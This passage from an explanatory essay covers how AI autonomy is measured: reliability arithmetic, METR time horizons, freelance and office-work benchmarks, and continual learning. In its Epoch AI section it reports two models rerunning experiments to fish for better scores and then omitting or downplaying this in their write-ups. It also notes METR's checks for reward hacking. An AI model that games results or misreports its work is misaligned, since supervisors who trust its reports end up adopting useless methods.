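| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it would let a model finish a project ten times as long about as often. Targeted training can therefore help a great deal when it fixes the weakest step. Suppose 49 steps each succeed 99.9 percent of the time and the last one, perhaps filling in an awkward web form, succeeds 60 percent of the time. The whole project then succeeds 57 percent of the time. If training raises the last step to 99 percent, that figure rises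 to 94 percent.

The formula is too pessimistic about a worker who can recover from mistakes. If a model makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and catches and repairs a fraction c of those errors, its effective success rate per step is

1 − e(1 − c)

If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes 90 percent of those errors, 99.9 percent of its steps end up correct. Learning to catch and fix nine errors in ten therefore improves reliability as much as learning to make a tenth as many. It may also be easier to teach, since the habit of checking finished work applies to many kinds of task. The agents in the OSWorld 2.0 tests put little effort into checking their work, so they had a lot of room to improve.

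The formula also assumes that failures are random, which is only partly true. METR ran GPT-5 several times on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average would be 50 percent. Given three tries at each task, it would succeed at least once on 87.5 percent of tasks if failures were purely random, but on only 62.5 percent with the pattern METR found.

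This makes it harder to get reliability by running a model repeatedly, but it is fairly encouraging for targeted training. A model that fails a task every time may lack a particular skill, which a developer can look for and train, whereas random slips are much harder to target.

### METR's time horizons

To calculate its time horizons, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. It runs a model six times on each task, checks the results for reward hacking and fits a curve, which in its usual form is

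P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent horizon of just under seven hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. But an employer who wants to leave a model unsupervised would care more about the 99 percent horizon than the 50 percent one.

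A horizon of 27 hours describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so they are closer to new freelancers than to experienced staff.

Estimates of long time horizons used to be very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, including 31 estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

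METR added harder tasks for its November report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to reach the estimate of up to 27 hours for the best public models. Cotra's January estimate was close to this, although by March she thought her guess was much too conservative.

ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found the growth rate more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

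Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for models. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the early growth in horizons, but it can't explain the recent growth, which has all been above 30 minutes.

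### Beyond well-defined software tasks

METR has found similar growth in time horizons outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

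The November report included some tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test is open-ended because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring before any answer can be right or wrong.

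Some companies now publish figures on the work their employees give to AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs for the software that runs finished models. An agent would need to do both kinds of work to run a research project alone.

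*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures with the horizons predicted from METR's data for equally capable models. At 80 percent success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply real horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, which is surprisingly short given the 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours. With β at 1, METR's formula would convert that rate to an 80 percent horizon of nearly 40 minutes, so agents seem to fail at quite a few short tasks as well as long ones.

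Some of those short tasks may have been impossible. If 15 percent of employees' requests can't be carried out as written, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures, is far ahead. Even so, the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to read METR's horizons as a forecast of unsupervised work. Colleagues' requests often leave out information that METR's instructions would include, and the model has to find it.

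### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent they tested did so on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

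This is some of the better evidence that trained skills can combine into finished work. A client wants a complete product, so an agent gets no credit for doing most of the steps well. If a project has 50 equally hard steps, the success rate on each step only has to rise from about 93 to 98 percent for the score to rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. The score could therefore rise this fast without any single dramatic improvement in the model.

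The index leaves out other parts of autonomy. The client has already decided what to make and written it down, the projects don't build on one another, and nobody has to deal with the consequences of the work over the following year.

Epoch AI's staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. These tasks look harder than freelance projects, perhaps because they require a model to gather its own context, or perhaps just because Epoch AI expects a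 lot of its employees.

### Inventing a training method

Another Epoch AI test comes much closer to setting an open-ended goal, and it bears directly on whether AI companies could automate their own training process. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

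On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure was 15 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then exaggerated what they had done. When their ideas didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both models recognised in their working notes that the reruns would inflate the scores, so noticing errors isn't enough for autonomy. A supervisor who trusted the write-ups would have adopted a useless method.

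Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on text about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

The Epoch AI test covered only one research problem, which is very little evidence, and none of the models tested was Fable 5.2. The result also doesn't contradict the original mathematics that models have helped produce. A proof is either valid or not, and a model can check it repeatedly using few resources. In the Epoch AI test, each experiment took substantial resources and gave noisy results, which the model had to interpret honestly.

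OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that carried out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What Fable 5.2 failed to notice

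In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, describes giving Fable 5.2 several goals and very little guidance. He asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about local governments' planned parks and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. It also began scheduling its own future work and asked permission to send public-records requests.

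Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment at a demonstration because he worried that the business would charge customers for something poor. Some of the systems the plan relied on didn't exist yet, and he doubted that the model could handle sales and marketing. The trial shows that Fable 5.2 can choose subtasks well for a new goal, but not whether it could run the business for a year, which is where autonomy would matter most.

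He also asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, as something fun and not punishing for the student. Fable 5.2 built a website covering 35 major works, with annotations from Auden's published criticism. It had other agents criticise every word and check the facts, and Mollick found no major errors.

The first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but "it did not notice any of these problems itself".

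Mollick wonders whether the fault lay in the model, in his instructions or in a difference of taste. For the first version, at least, it seems fairly clear that the model was at fault, since he had asked for something fun. In terms of the earlier formula, the model's agents caught nearly all errors of fact and almost none of this kind. More agents of the same sort would probably not have helped, because they would have missed the same errors.

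Another of Mollick's trials went wrong because the model did not stop when it should have. Fable 5.2 and a group of agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds of uneven quality in two days, and he told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had. A few days later, the number of new worlds had fallen from hundreds a day to about ten. The agents had built a bureaucracy to manage the polishing and written 87,000 words of rules for it, according to 凤凰网. Each rule may have seemed sensible when an agent wrote it, but a human manager would probably have noticed much sooner that the agents were mainly producing rules.

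### Learning on the job

A person who made these mistakes in the first month of a job would make fewer of them by the sixth. Continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience in use, is part of autonomy, but most current tests don't measure it. METR's runs are independent, and every project in the Remote Labor Index is separate, so a model that learned nothing from its work would lose no points on either.

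The easiest approach is to save information outside the model's weights, without changing them. The harness might keep a file of notes, such as "this client wants the short version first", and put the relevant ones in the context window next time. Notes take little compute, and people can read and correct them. They work well for facts and preferences but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and the model has to select what is worth writing down. Notes can also grow too long, as Fable 5.2's 87,000 words of rules show.

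The second approach changes the weights. Developers already do this slowly when they train a new model on records of how people used the last one. To do it quickly for one customer, a developer can train a small set of extra weights and leave the main model as it was. The main danger is forgetting. Besides mixing in old tasks, a developer can use elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

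total error = error on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value before the new training, wᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on it. The method lets weights change freely unless the old tasks depend on them. A large λ protects old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones. The method needs a good estimate of F, which is harder to get for a model with thousands of skills than for one with two.

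Patel's proposal combines the two approaches. After a user has worked with a copy of the model for a week, the original is trained to make the same predictions as the copy, which moves the lessons from the copy's context window into the original's weights. Other researchers are trying to design models in which some of the weights change as the model reads. The ARC contest entries that trained on each new puzzle were a simple version of this, but they didn't have to retain what they learned for the next puzzle.

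By late 2026, models had started to improve with practice, though no one had announced a breakthrough in changing their weights. Epoch AI has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. The weights of these models are fixed when customers use them, so the improvement presumably came from information carried over between games.

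This result weakens the claim that language models can't learn from experience, since earlier models improved little on the same test. But ten rounds of one game are much easier to learn from than six months in an office. The rules of the game stay the same, and a record of all ten rounds may well fit in a context window. An employee has to learn from thousands of small events, most of them irrelevant, and the useful ones may not matter again for weeks. A more demanding test would give a model the same job for six months, with new tasks each month, and compare its mistakes in the last month with those in the first.
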